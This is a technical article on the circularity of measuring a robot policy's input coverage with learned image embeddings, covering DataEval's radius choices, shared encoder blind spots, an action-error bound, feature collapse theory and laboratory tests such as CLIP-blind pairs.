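# Circularity in Measuring a Robot Policy's Input Coverage with Learned Embeddings

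## What coverage in an embedding space means and where the circularity arises

Embedding coverage estimates how much of a robot's input in use will resemble data its developers already have. To compute it, a developer passes camera images, and sometimes written instructions, through a trained network that turns each into a list of numbers, then measures how far each expected input lies from its nearest neighbour in the dataset. The method needs no robot time or labels, and it scales to datasets too large to inspect manually. But the trained network determines which inputs count as similar, and the robot's control model often contains the same network or a closely related one. If neither the trained network nor the control model captures a difference between two scenes, the robot may act wrongly and the coverage figure will not indicate the problem.

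### Encoders, embeddings and robot policies

The trained network is an encoder, and the list of numbers is an embedding. The list often runs to several hundred entries or more, and one can treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions, where distance stands for dissimilarity. A common choice of distance starts from the cosine similarity of two embeddings $u$ and $v$,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

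which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Cosine distance is one minus this number. A similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees, and 0.99 to about 8.

The meaning of a short distance depends on how the encoder was trained. OpenAI trained CLIP on images and their captions from the web, with a separate encoder for each. Training raises the similarity between an image and its own caption and lowers its similarity to the other captions in the same batch. Google's SigLIP keeps the two encoders but uses a sigmoid function to score every image-caption pairing separately as a match or a mismatch, which is why *Unveiling the Potential of Vision-Language-Action Models with Open-Ended Multimodal Instructions* (2025) calls it a CLIP model with a more effective loss. Its successor, SigLIP 2, processed 40 billion image-text examples in training, according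 to *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026). Meta's DINO family is trained on images alone, without captions or labels. A student network receives one crop of a picture and learns to reproduce a teacher network's output for a different crop. The teacher is a slowly moving average of the student. None of these training methods uses robot actions.

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) writes it as $\pi(A_t \mid o_t)$, where the observation $o_t$ holds the images, the instruction and the robot's joint state, and $A_t$ is a short run of future actions. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy from the company Physical Intelligence that takes two or three camera images as part of its input and outputs runs of 50 actions. Developers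 usually start from a vision-language model, which joins a pretrained image encoder to a pretrained language model, an approach *SigLIP 2* (2025) calls the common paradigm. The image encoder cuts each picture into patches and produces an embedding for each. A small projector maps these embeddings into the language model's input space, and the language model, or an action module attached to it, generates the actions.

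A coverage calculation normally uses one vector per image, made by pooling the features of the image's many patches. The policy typically keeps the patch features separate. A pooled coverage metric may therefore lose details that the policy can still use, even if both start from identical encoder weights.

### The coverage formula

Let $D$ be the dataset, $Q$ the distribution of inputs that the developer expects in use, $\varphi$ the encoder and $r$ a chosen radius. Embedding coverage is the probability that an expected input lies within $r$ of its nearest data point:

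$$C_r(D)=\Pr_{x\sim Q}\Big[\min_{d\in D}\operatorname{dist}\big(\varphi(x),\varphi(d)\big)\le r\Big].$$

In practice, the developer collects a sample of expected inputs and calculates the share that passes. The result depends on $Q$, $\varphi$ and $r$ as much as on the data. If the sample contains no night scenes, no encoder will reveal that the dataset lacks them. With a large enough $r$, any nonempty dataset reaches 100% coverage.

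A similar definition appeared earlier in database research. In *Identifying Insufficient Data Coverage for Ordinal Continuous-Valued Attributes*, Asudeh, Shahbazi and colleagues (2021) count a point as covered when at least $k$ data points lie within a set radius of it; the formula above is the case $k=1$. They suggest a $k$ of around 30 and a radius small enough that the data points inside it have similar "behaviors" to that point. For a robot, the relevant behaviour is the correct action.

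One of their experiments shows why coverage is worth measuring. They deleted every training point from one patch of a picture of a cat, then trained classifiers to decide whether a point in the picture belonged to the cat or the background. The best classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 95% overall but only 62% inside the patch. It had connected the outline of the cat's body across the gap, cutting off an ear. When they put the missing points back, performance in the patch rose to match the rest of the picture. They also noted that a gap entirely inside the cat's body might have done no harm, so poor coverage indicates a risk of failure but doesn't prove that a model will fail.

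The coordinates in that experiment were positions in the picture. In others they were longitude and latitude, or flight delays. None of these required training a model, and the hole in the data was visible regardless of the classifier's predictions. Embedding coverage keeps the geometry but replaces those coordinates with an encoder's output. The requirement that neighbours behave alike then becomes an assumption about the encoder.

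### How DataEval sets the radius

DataEval, a Python library for data scientists, developers and test engineers, applies the same idea to image embeddings and offers two ways to choose the radius. The "naive" method fixes it in advance, from the number of samples $n$, the number of embedding dimensions $d$ and the required number of neighbours $k$. The formula in DataEval is equivalent to

$$r=\left(\frac{2k}{n}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(1+d/2)}{\pi^{d/2}}\right)^{1/d},$$

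where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The formula comes from setting the volume of a $d$-dimensional ball equal to $2k/n$. If the data filled a cube of side 1 evenly, a region of volume $k/n$ would hold $k$ points on average, and the factor of 2 adds a margin.

That reasoning suits a few dimensions, and Asudeh and colleagues used three attributes by default in their experiments. It works poorly for the embeddings of large encoders. With 1,000 images, 20 required neighbours and embeddings of 768 numbers, a common width, the radius is about 6.7. Two random points in a 768-dimensional unit cube lie about 11.3 apart, with very little variation, so even uniform data would count as uncovered at every point. Most of the volume of a ball of that radius falls outside the cube. Increasing the number of images from a thousand to a million shrinks the radius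 by less than 1%. Real embeddings are much closer together than uniform points, and whether they pass such a test depends heavily on how tightly the encoder packs them.

The adaptive method, which is the default, sets its radius from the data. It computes each sample's distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour and flags the samples with the largest distances. In the current version, DataEval sets $k$ to 20 and the flagged share to 1%. This is a sensible way to rank images by how isolated they are. An engineer who looks through the flagged images may find that a dataset full of cows has only one or two on beaches, to use the example in DataEval's *Coverage*. The engineer still has to work out why an image is isolated.

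An assessor cannot use the ranking to certify a dataset's coverage, because the user chooses what share of images to flag before the calculation starts. If that share is 1%, ten images in a thousand are flagged whether they come from one kitchen on one afternoon or from a hundred kitchens over a year, and "99% covered" only restates the user's choice. An assessor could instead apply the radius from one dataset to a second, where the flagged share could differ. That would show how the second dataset compares with the first, but someone would still have to establish that the radius was small enough for the task.

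Unlike the formula above, DataEval's two methods do not use the distribution $Q$ of expected inputs. They compare each sample with the other samples in the same dataset, so they cannot flag a condition that is wholly absent. DataEval's *Dataset Bias and Coverage* gives the example of vehicle images from urban, suburban and rural sites, all taken in daylight. Each group can look well populated even though the dataset has no night images. For such cases the library has a separate "completeness" score, the effective number of dimensions that the data occupy divided by the number available. In safety assessment, completeness refers instead to whether the data reach every part of the operational design domain (ODD), the stated range of conditions for which the developer intends the system. The library's score is also computed from embeddings, and the same documentation warns that with a weak or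 unsuitable encoder these scores reflect the encoder's limitations rather than the properties of the data.

### A cup and a plate

The following example is invented. A developer has 1,000 demonstrations of a robot arm picking up a cup, and in every one of them the cup stands to the left of a plate. The developer also has photographs of 200 scenes that the robot can expect in use. The cup is on the left in 100 of them and on the right in the other 100. The encoder gives a scene and its mirror image a cosine similarity of 0.99, and the developer counts an expected scene as covered if some demonstration reaches 0.95, which is a radius of 0.05 in cosine distance. Suppose that every left-hand scene has a demonstration above the threshold and that every right-hand scene mirrors some demonstration. Then

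$$C_{0.05}(D)=\frac{100+100}{200}=100\%.$$

A handwritten list of arrangements has two entries, cup on the left and cup on the right, and the demonstrations cover one of the two.

Tightening the threshold to 0.995 would expose the missing half. But suppose an ordinary change of lighting lowers the similarity to 0.97. The stricter threshold would reject left-hand scenes in which the demonstrated motion still works. No radius can accept the lighting change and reject the change in cup position, because the encoder places the lighting change farther away. The adaptive method does no better, since it would flag ten of the 1,000 demonstrations, all with the cup on the left.

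The left-right difference is a blind spot of this encoder, meaning a difference between inputs that affects the correct action but barely changes the embedding. The distance between the two correct motions, one to each side of the plate, is the correct-action difference. If the policy's encoder also gives the two scenes nearly the same embedding, the blind spot is shared. Unless some other input tells the scenes apart, the policy will then produce nearly the same motion for both, and the gripper will close on empty table in half of the expected scenes. The next section turns this argument into a bound on the policy's error. The figure of 0.99 applies only to this example, but laboratory tests discussed later show that real encoders do have trouble with left and right.

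The two encoders may also differ. If only the policy's encoder separates left from right, the policy has the information it needs to act correctly but still has no demonstration of how, and the 100% coverage figure is still misleading. If only the coverage encoder separates them, coverage drops to 50% at a suitable threshold, and the developer learns of the gap before the robot fails. A large distance can therefore be a useful warning even when the encoder is imperfect, but a small distance is reassuring only about the kinds of difference the encoder detects.

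### Which encoders sit inside current policies

One response is to measure coverage with a separate model, such as CLIP or DINO. Such a measure is an outside-encoder metric, whereas an own-encoder metric uses the internal features of the policy being assessed. In *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs*, Gao, Sadigh and colleagues (2026) use distances of both kinds to find the demonstrations nearest to a test task. They compare embeddings from π0, its successor π0.5 and Google's Gemini Robotics On-Device with those from SigLIP 2 and DINOv3. They are selecting examples for a second model to analyse, so they do not report a coverage percentage, but a coverage metric would use the same distance calculation.

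They also make the best case for using a policy's features. They argue that training on robot data should make the embedding sensitive to changes that call for different behaviour, while the earlier training on web data keeps it stable under changes that don't. This is plausible to the extent that the training succeeded. But if the features come from the policy being assessed, a failure in that training affects both the robot and the metric.

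"Outside" can also be a misleading label, because a few encoders recur across policies. OpenVLA, an open policy trained on 970,000 robot episodes, passes each image through both SigLIP and DINOv2 and joins the results (*OpenVLA*, 2024). Its faster successor, OpenVLA-OFT, keeps both encoders (*Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2025). Black and colleagues built π0 on PaliGemma, a vision-language model that combines a 400-million-parameter SigLIP encoder with a Gemma language model (*PaliGemma*, 2024). *Running VLAs at Real-time Speed* (2025) confirms that π0 uses this encoder. π0.5 has the same backbone, and *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) reports that developers still widely use π0.5 as a base for fine-tuning. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) moved to Gemma 3 and started from its image encoder, which is also a 400-million-parameter variant of SigLIP (*Gemma 3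 Technical Report*, 2025).

| Policy | Image encoder | Public encoders that are the same or close relatives |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT | SigLIP and DINOv2 together | SigLIP, DINOv2; CLIP by training method |
| π0, π0.5 | SigLIP, through PaliGemma | SigLIP; CLIP by training method |
| π0.7 | SigLIP variant, through Gemma 3 | SigLIP, Gemma 3's encoder; CLIP by training method |
| GR00T N1.5 | Encoder of the Eagle 2.5 vision-language model, frozen | Eagle 2.5's encoder, with identical weights |
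| GR00T N1.7 | Encoder of Cosmos-Reason2-2B, which has the Qwen3-VL architecture | Cosmos-Reason2's encoder; others only after tracing Qwen3-VL's |

The last two rows come from Kadam and Parsa's account of GR00T, NVIDIA's line of policies for humanoid robots. NVIDIA changed the backbone between releases, so an encoder independent of one version may not be independent of the next.

Two encoders with the same origin can still differ. OpenVLA's developers found that they had to keep training the image encoder on robot data to get good performance, and they suspected that the original weights lacked fine spatial detail. The SigLIP encoder in OpenVLA therefore differs from the public one, perhaps in just the respects that matter for grasping. A policy can also be related to an encoder it does not contain. Some methods train a policy's features to resemble those of DINOv2 or another frozen encoder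 during fine-tuning and then discard that encoder, so an assessor who read only the finished policy's list of components would miss the link. *Representation Alignment Is Only as Good as the Teacher's Behavioral Structure* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines this practice in detail.

For OpenVLA, neither SigLIP nor DINOv2 is an outside encoder in any strong sense. DINOv2 is a better candidate for the π0 family, since it was trained without captions. That difference in training is a reason to hope that its blind spots also differ, but someone has to test whether they do. Policies may also come to depend less on SigLIP over time. Google's Gemma 4 12B has no separate image encoder and feeds patches of pixels straight into the language model, as *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* notes, so a policy built on such a model would not contain SigLIP's image encoder.

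### What an assessor needs to know

A coverage number that a computer could produce overnight, and that reliably fell whenever an important condition was missing, would save a great deal of robot testing. Black and colleagues trained π0 on about 10,000 hours of robot demonstrations, which is more than an assessor can watch, and Ai and colleagues concede that the breadth of their training data makes it hard to quantify how novel a test instruction is. In its guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) already expects developers to show that their data are complete and representative, meaning that conditions appear in the data in proportion to how often they occur in use. For a coverage number to count as evidence, someone has to show, without using the same encoder, that inputs the encoder places within $r$ of the data call for nearly the same action as their neighbours across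 the whole ODD.

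## Theory of what a trained encoder discards

A policy's error on a new input has three sources: how sharply its actions change with the embedding, how well it learned the nearest training example, and how much the correct action differs between that example and the new input. Measuring coverage with the policy's own encoder limits only the first. The third can be large wherever the encoder has discarded a difference that matters, and several theoretical results explain why training tends to discard differences that did not matter in the training data.

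### A bound on the action error

Divide the policy into an encoder $\varphi$, which turns the whole input (images, instruction and joint state) into an embedding, and an action head $h$, which turns the embedding into an action, so that $\pi(x)=h(\varphi(x))$. Write $a^*(x)$ for the correct action. Suppose some training input $d$ lies within $r$ of $x$ in the policy's own embedding space. By the triangle inequality,

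$$\|\pi(x)-a^*(x)\|\le\|\pi(x)-\pi(d)\|+\|\pi(d)-a^*(d)\|+\|a^*(d)-a^*(x)\|\le Lr+\varepsilon(d)+\Delta(d,x).$$

The first term contains $L$, the Lipschitz constant of the action head, which is the most the head's output can change per unit of change in the embedding. The second term, $\varepsilon(d)$, is the policy's error on the training input, which the developer can measure against the demonstration. The third term, $\Delta(d,x)$, is the correct-action difference, which depends on the task. The encoder affects it only by determining which training input counts as near.

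The same argument in reverse shows that the error at $x$ is at least $\Delta(d,x)-Lr-\varepsilon(d)$. When $Lr$ and $\varepsilon(d)$ are small, the policy's error is therefore almost exactly the difference between the correct actions at $d$ and $x$.

Suppose that the policy's encoder also gives the two scenes in the invented cup-and-plate example a cosine similarity of 0.99, which is a Euclidean distance of about 0.14 for embeddings of length 1. Suppose too that the two grasp points are 40 cm apart, the policy misses by 1 cm on its training scenes, and $L$ is 10 cm per unit of distance. The first term, the only one the coverage metric limits, is then 1.4 cm, and the error on the right-hand scene lies between 37.6 and 42.4 cm.

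Even that guarantee holds only if the metric measures distance over everything the action head receives. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that policies such as π0 and GR00T typically pass the head the internal states of all input tokens rather than one vector. A metric that pools those states loses the guarantee.

Policies that output a distribution over actions need a different version of the bound. π0, for example, starts from random noise and can produce different actions for the same input. There may also be several correct actions, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, and averaging them may steer the robot into it. One option is to measure the policy's error as the distance to the nearest correct action. The third term then becomes the greatest distance from any action that is correct at $d$ to the nearest one that is correct at $x$. Another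 option is to compare whole distributions by their Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. This distance also obeys the triangle inequality, so the bound keeps its three terms, and $L$ now describes how fast the distribution changes. But because it is an average, it can hide rare failures. A policy that acts correctly 99% of the time and misses by 50 cm in the remaining 1% has a Wasserstein error of only 0.5 cm.

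In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a robot whose error came almost entirely from the third term. They trained a diffusion policy, which generates actions by removing noise in steps, on 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup at evenly spaced positions. They scored how closely its output matched the nearest training motion, with 1 for an exact replay and 0.5 for a motion halfway between the two nearest. With distracting objects in view, the score stayed close to 1. When they placed the cup between training positions, the policy replayed the motion for one of the neighbouring positions instead of blending them. Even a picture of a cat or a dog produced a motion from the training set. For a policy like this, $\pi(x)$ equals $\pi(d)$ for some demonstration $d$, and the error is the difference between that demonstration's motion and the right one. The policy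 also jumps between motions as the input changes, so no modest $L$ holds everywhere. He, Liu and colleagues attribute the behaviour to training large models on small datasets, and it may fade in policies trained on thousands of hours of data.

### What each kind of metric limits

Reducing $r$ in an own-encoder metric reduces the first term but not the third. If two scenes have identical embeddings, $r$ is zero but the 40 cm remains.

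Closeness under an outside-encoder metric does not guarantee that even the first term is small. Two inputs that are close in DINO's space may be far apart in the policy's, unless someone shows that the policy's features vary smoothly with DINO's. Closeness in DINO's space also does not limit the correct-action difference. The practical reason to use an outside encoder is that it may separate inputs that the policy's encoder merges. An assessor needs actions to estimate the third term, for example with the behavioural structure metric, which compares embedding distances with expert actions.

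The table covers cases where a new input $x$ differs from a training input $d$ in a way that matters and the policy performs well on $d$.

| Coverage encoder | Policy's encoder | Coverage result | Action error at $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separates the inputs | Separates them | Gap reported | Unknown: the policy has the information but no demonstration |
| Separates the inputs | Merges them | Gap reported | About $\Delta(d,x)$ |
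| Merges the inputs | Separates them | No gap reported | Unknown: the policy has the information but no demonstration |
| Merges the inputs | Merges them | No gap reported | About $\Delta(d,x)$ |

A coverage metric that uses the policy's own encoder, computed on everything the head receives, separates two inputs exactly when the policy's encoder does. It therefore never detects a gap where the policy's encoder merges uncovered inputs with covered ones, and those are the gaps where the bound guarantees a large error.

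The remedy also depends on whether the policy's encoder separates left from right. If it does, the developer can add demonstrations with the cup on the right and retrain. If it merges them and stays frozen, the new demonstrations give the head two conflicting targets for one embedding. A head trained on squared error will output their average, which in this example is the plate, and a head that samples actions will pick a side at random. Either way, the error averages at least half of $\Delta$ across the two scenes however many demonstrations the developer adds, so the encoder itself has to change.

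### The core-set bound and its assumption

A well-known theorem appears to promise more. Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, wanted to choose which images in a large collection were worth labelling. They proved that if every image lies within $\delta$ of a labelled one, then with probability at least $1-\gamma$ the classifier's average loss over all $n$ images is at most

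$$\delta\,(\lambda_\ell+\lambda_\eta BC)+\sqrt{\frac{B^2\log(1/\gamma)}{2n}}.$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes, $B$ is the largest possible loss, $\lambda_\ell$ limits how fast the loss changes with the input, and $\lambda_\eta$ limits how fast the true class probabilities change. The proof compares an unlabelled image with its labelled neighbour. Replacing the image's class probabilities with the neighbour's changes the expected loss by at most $\delta\lambda_\eta BC$, and replacing its loss with the neighbour's changes it by at most $\delta\lambda_\ell$. The neighbour's loss is zero under the theorem's assumption that the classifier fits its labelled images perfectly. The square-root term accounts for sampling error.

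These pieces correspond to the three terms for a robot. $\delta\lambda_\ell$ corresponds to $Lr$, and perfect fit removes $\varepsilon(d)$. The correct-action difference becomes $\delta\lambda_\eta BC$, which is small at short distances only because the theorem assumes that the right answer changes smoothly. Anyone assessing embedding coverage has to show that this assumption holds.

The assumption is also much stronger for embeddings than for images. Sener and Savarese proved their result for distances between inputs, but in their experiments they measured distances between activations in the network's last fully connected layer. Different images differ in at least one pixel, so for any finite collection of images some finite $\lambda_\eta$ satisfies the assumption, though it may be very large. But two images with different labels can have the same activations, in which case no finite $\lambda_\eta$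 satisfies it.

The other constant is hard to determine too. Their formula for $\lambda_\ell$ multiplies $\sqrt{C-1}/C$ by $\alpha$ once for each layer, where $\alpha$ is the largest sum of absolute weights entering any neuron. With ten classes, 16 layers and an $\alpha$ of 2, the result is nearly 20,000. Rescaling a classifier's weights can shrink $\alpha$ without changing the winning class, as they note, but rescaling a policy's weights would change its actions.

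The method still worked for its purpose. It beat every alternative they tried on three image-classification tasks, by the widest margin when the network could also learn from unlabelled images, which they attributed to better features. This is decent evidence that a network's own features help in choosing what to label next. Mistakes matter more in a safety assessment, because a missed gap may go unnoticed until the robot fails, while a poor choice of what to label wastes some labelling effort.

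### The case for ignoring differences

An encoder that kept every difference between inputs would be a poor basis for measuring coverage. A shadow across a table changes far more pixels than a cup moved by a few centimetres, and a metric that flagged every shadow would make the gaps that matter hard to find. Gao and colleagues therefore argue for using a policy's own features, because training favours features that ignore the shadow and keep the cup's position.

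Experiments support this. In *Control-oriented Clustering of Visual Latent Representation*, Qi, Yin and Yang (2024) trained policies on 500 demonstrations to push a T-shaped block onto a target. They sorted the images into eight classes according to whether the block had to move left or right, move up or down, and turn clockwise or anticlockwise. As training went on, embeddings within a class drew together and the class averages spread apart, even though the network was never given the classes. The pattern also appeared, slightly weaker, with 64 and 216 classes. In these tasks, then, images with nearby embeddings tended to have similar control goals.

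But the block and target started at random positions, so the demonstrations included many different pushes. An encoder can ignore wall colour because colour never matters to the task, or ignore which side of the plate the cup is on because that never changed in the data. The training loss is the same in both cases. The argument for own-encoder metrics shows that ignoring *irrelevant* differences is good, but doesn't prove that the differences the encoder ignores are irrelevant across the operational design domain.

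### Feature collapse

Feature collapse occurs when an encoder maps unfamiliar inputs to the same embeddings as familiar ones. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) studied it in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, using networks that feed their embeddings into a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. Such a model should be uncertain about unfamiliar inputs, but often isn't.

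They traced the problem to the training objective, which has one term for fitting the data and another that penalises complexity. Once the network fits the data well, it can still lower the penalty by squeezing its features together. In a two-dimensional example with two clusters of training points, an unconstrained network flattened the plane onto a single line, which put a point far from both clusters on top of one of them.

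A test on real images used models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, and measured whether their uncertainty separated those pictures from photographs of house numbers. One unconstrained model scored 0.498, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, although it classified CIFAR-10 with 93.6% accuracy. A constrained version scored 0.959, but the two also used different network architectures, so the constraint may not explain the whole gap. Still, a developer who checked only the unconstrained model's accuracy on familiar inputs would have seen nothing wrong.

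The constraint limits distortion in both directions. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, write it as

$$K_L\,d_I(x_1,x_2)\le d_F\big(f(x_1),f(x_2)\big)\le K_U\,d_I(x_1,x_2),$$

where $d_I$ is distance between inputs and $d_F$ is distance between their features. The left-hand inequality prevents collapse. It would also limit the third term of the error bound: if correct actions change by at most $\lambda$ per unit of input distance, then a feature distance of $r$ implies a correct-action difference of at most $\lambda r/K_L$. The difficulty is finding an input distance for which $\lambda$ is reasonably small. For pixels it isn't, since moving a small cup changes few pixels and a great deal of the correct motion. The constraint therefore moves the smoothness assumption from the embedding back to the input.

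*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) proposes that developers test for collapse directly by withholding a section of the training data and checking whether its features collapse during evaluation.

### The domain feature collapse theorem

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, ask what happens when all the training data come from a single domain, such as X-rays or satellite images. They assume that each input has two statistically independent parts: class features $x_y$, which determine the label $y$ in the training data, and domain features $x_d$, which identify the kind of image. They also assume that training finds a representation $z$ that keeps all the information about the label and otherwise compresses as far as possible, by minimising

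$$I(x;z)-\beta I(z;y).$$

$I$ is mutual information, the amount of information one variable contains about another, and $\beta$ sets the balance between compression and prediction. By the theorem, $I(x_d;z)=0$, so the representation holds no domain information.

The proof compares possible representations. Those that keep all the label information have the same $I(z;y)$, so the best of them is the one with the least total information. A representation built only from domain features is ruled out because these features carry no information about the label. One built from both domain and class features carries more information than necessary, which leaves a representation built from class features alone. For example, in a dataset made up entirely of X-rays, knowing that an image is an X-ray doesn't help with the diagnosis, so the best representation leaves that fact out.

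Yang and colleagues acknowledge that full compression is an idealisation. For partial compression, they use Fano's inequality, which sets a minimum error rate for any prediction from limited information. If a representation holds 0.1 bit about which of two equally likely domains an image came from, every detector built on it will be wrong at least about 32% of the time. The theorem's use is also limited because mutual information here describes variation within the training data, not how the network responds to a kind of image it has never received. Training doesn't preserve a response to such images, though one remains possible.

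Yang and colleagues ran experiments on eleven single-domain datasets, including butterflies, playing cards, colon tissue and satellite images. They trained classifiers on two thirds of the classes in each dataset, then tested how well various detectors recognised images from the remaining classes and from other domains as unfamiliar. Their main score is the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate. A perfect detector scores 0% and random guessing scores 95%. The averages below exclude the rock dataset. All the detectors in the table use nearest-neighbour distance, the same basic calculation as embedding coverage.

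| Features | New classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, frozen | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 61.9% | 25.4% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Frozen DINOv2, then fine-tuned DINOv2 | 65.2% | 3.2% |
| Frozen DINOv2, then fine-tuned ResNet-50 | 64.3% | 2.5% |

The two DINOv2 rows give the most informative comparison because they differ only in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning made the features somewhat better at recognising new classes and far worse at recognising other domains. With other detectors, the fine-tuned classifiers scored between 16% and 48% on other domains.

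The last two rows show the proposed remedy, a two-stage detector. The first stage measures an input's distance to its 50 nearest training images in frozen DINOv2 space and rejects the input if that distance exceeds the 99th percentile for the training data. The second stage applies a detector in the fine-tuned classifier's space to the remaining inputs. This nearly removes the failure on other domains, with little loss of performance elsewhere.

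It depends on a clean dataset, though. The rock images included outliers, one of them apparently a marble countertop, which raised the first-stage threshold so much that the error rate on other domains was still 52.5%. Lowering the threshold to the 98th percentile cut the error rate to 27.9% but rejected more familiar images. Outliers can inflate a coverage radius set from the data in the same way.

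For robots, the more serious limit is in the middle column. A cup on the unfamiliar side of a plate is more like a new class of satellite image than a chest X-ray among colon slides. Frozen features barely beat guessing on that kind of input, and adding the second stage still left error rates of around 65%. An earlier paper, *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2025), offers an explanation. It proves that an ideally compressed representation, trained without labels, drops any feature that is independent of its training objective, however much that feature matters later. It also cites the No Free Generalization theorem, under which every compressed representation fails to predict some label that a fuller one would predict. Every outside encoder that compresses its input therefore has blind spots. For instance, if captions seldom mention which side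 of a plate a cup is on, CLIP's training would do little to make it encode that detail.

### Do the results carry over to imitation?

Robot policies learn from demonstrated actions rather than class labels. The algebra still mostly holds if one rounds the actions to a finite grid, because the proof's target variable can be a motion as well as a class label such as a diagnosis. But a motion carries far more information than a diagnosis, so a policy has to keep more of the image, including positions and angles that a classifier could discard.

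The compression assumption has weaker support. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Latent Redundancy in Behavior Cloning* that ordinary imitation training puts no explicit limit on redundant information. When they added a penalty on $I(x;z)$, performance improved consistently on two sets of simulated robot tasks. If ordinary training had already compressed fully, the penalty would have had little to remove. A developer who adds the penalty may get a better policy on the benchmark but a worse instrument for measuring coverage.

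The closest robot evidence concerns instructions. Developers often record one task many times in the same scene, so the image $v$ nearly determines the instruction $\ell$. *APT* (2026) describes this as the normal state of most VLA datasets. Lian and colleagues express the consequence as

$$I(a;\ell\mid v)\le H(\ell\mid v),$$

where $a$ is the action and $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty that remains. If the image fixes the instruction, the right-hand side is zero, and the instruction adds nothing that could improve the policy's predictions. They trained a policy with the instructions hidden, and it succeeded in 44.6% of trials on 24 simulated tasks, against 47.8% with instructions. On LIBERO Goal, a set of tasks in which the same scene can call for several different actions, success without instructions was 9.8%, against 97.4% with them. The policy learned to use language when the data required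 it.

A test that removes the image from the policy's input points to the same conclusion. *LA4VLA* (2026) reports that opposite instructions produced clearly different motions when each was paired with its usual image. Without the image, a measure of the separation between those motions fell from 0.55 to nearly zero. A missing image is an unusual input, so this test alone can't show that the policy had ignored the instructions.

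The loss is also only partial. On another simulated benchmark, the policy trained without instructions almost never succeeded, while the ordinary version succeeded 55.2% of the time, so the ordinary version must have been using its instructions to some extent.

*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) extends the inequality from images to visual embeddings, on the grounds that processing an image cannot add information. This step also requires the embedding to keep everything in the image that bears on the action. Suppose the instruction "pick up the cup on the right" is redundant given the image, but the embedding loses which side of the plate the cup is on. The instruction is then the only source of that fact. A policy trained on such pairs could use language to make up for what the embedding loses, and an image-only coverage metric would miss that as well.

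As in the theorem, imitation training gives a policy no reason to keep information that is constant or redundant in its demonstrations. But the theorem's guarantee doesn't carry over, and training doesn't reliably erase that information. The incentive to discard it should be strongest when a developer fine-tunes a general policy on data from one site, which is close to the single-domain setting. In that case, the results from Yang, Kar and colleagues favour checking for unfamiliar surroundings with a copy of the encoder frozen before fine-tuning. The copy is easy to keep, but it retains any blind spots the encoder had before it was trained on the robot data.

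## Laboratory tests of what image encoders miss

Researchers can test what an encoder misses without using a robot. They take inputs that plainly differ and measure the distance between their embeddings, or how well a simple classifier can distinguish the inputs using those embeddings. In such tests, CLIP and related encoders often lose information about which object is on which side when they pool an image into one vector, although the patch features keep that information. DINO encoders capture fine detail better, but are no better than CLIP at detecting that two objects have swapped places when the camera has also moved. Both families' embeddings also vary with things that should make no difference to a robot, such as the make of the camera.

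### Pairs of inputs that CLIP merges

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searches two large public photograph collections for pairs of images that CLIP confuses. It keeps pairs whose cosine similarity is above 0.95 for CLIP but below 0.6 for DINOv2, and calls them CLIP-blind pairs. It turns 150 of them into a benchmark of 300 questions about their visible differences, such as whether a dog faces left or right. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly, which guessing achieves 25% of the time.

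People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. The team tested vision-language models from 2023, and only GPT-4V and Gemini beat guessing. GPT-4V trailed people by more than 50 percentage points. The team then sorted the failures into nine patterns and gave a range of CLIP-type encoders a simpler caption-matching test. Larger encoders with more training data did better on two patterns, colour and the state of an object, but not on the other seven. A SigLIP encoder matched 66.7% of the colour pairs but only 20% of the position pairs. Each pattern had only 15 pairs, so small differences between encoders are unreliable.

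Two of the vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, contain CLIP's image encoder, and their scores across the nine patterns correlated with CLIP's at above 0.7. This is weak evidence of a shared blind spot, because there are only nine data points and some patterns may be hard for any model. An experiment with LLaVA gives stronger evidence that the errors depend on the encoder. When the team mixed DINOv2 features into its input, its answers on the CLIP-blind pairs improved until DINOv2 made up about three quarters of the mixture, though the model also got worse at following instructions.

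Newer models do much better on some differences of this kind. *Same Space or Not* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed models four views of a room, one rendered after a change to the scene. GPT-6 Astra Pro picked out the changed view in 92.1% of cases where two objects had swapped places, close to the 97.0% for people. When an object had only moved, it succeeded in 27.2% of cases, compared with 71.6% for people, and when one had rotated, in 7.2%, compared with 76.0%. The task differs from the earlier benchmark, so these scores don't measure progress since 2023, but they show that models newer than GPT-4V still have trouble with spatial detail.

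The search for CLIP-blind pairs relies on DINOv2 to distinguish the two images. If DINOv2 also gives them nearly the same embedding, their DINOv2 similarity stays above 0.6 and the search discards the pair. It can therefore find only blind spots that CLIP has and DINOv2 lacks. The discarded pairs may be the most important ones for OpenVLA, which contains both SigLIP and DINOv2. The search also selects extreme cases, so it does not estimate how often two close neighbours in CLIP's space differ in a way that matters.

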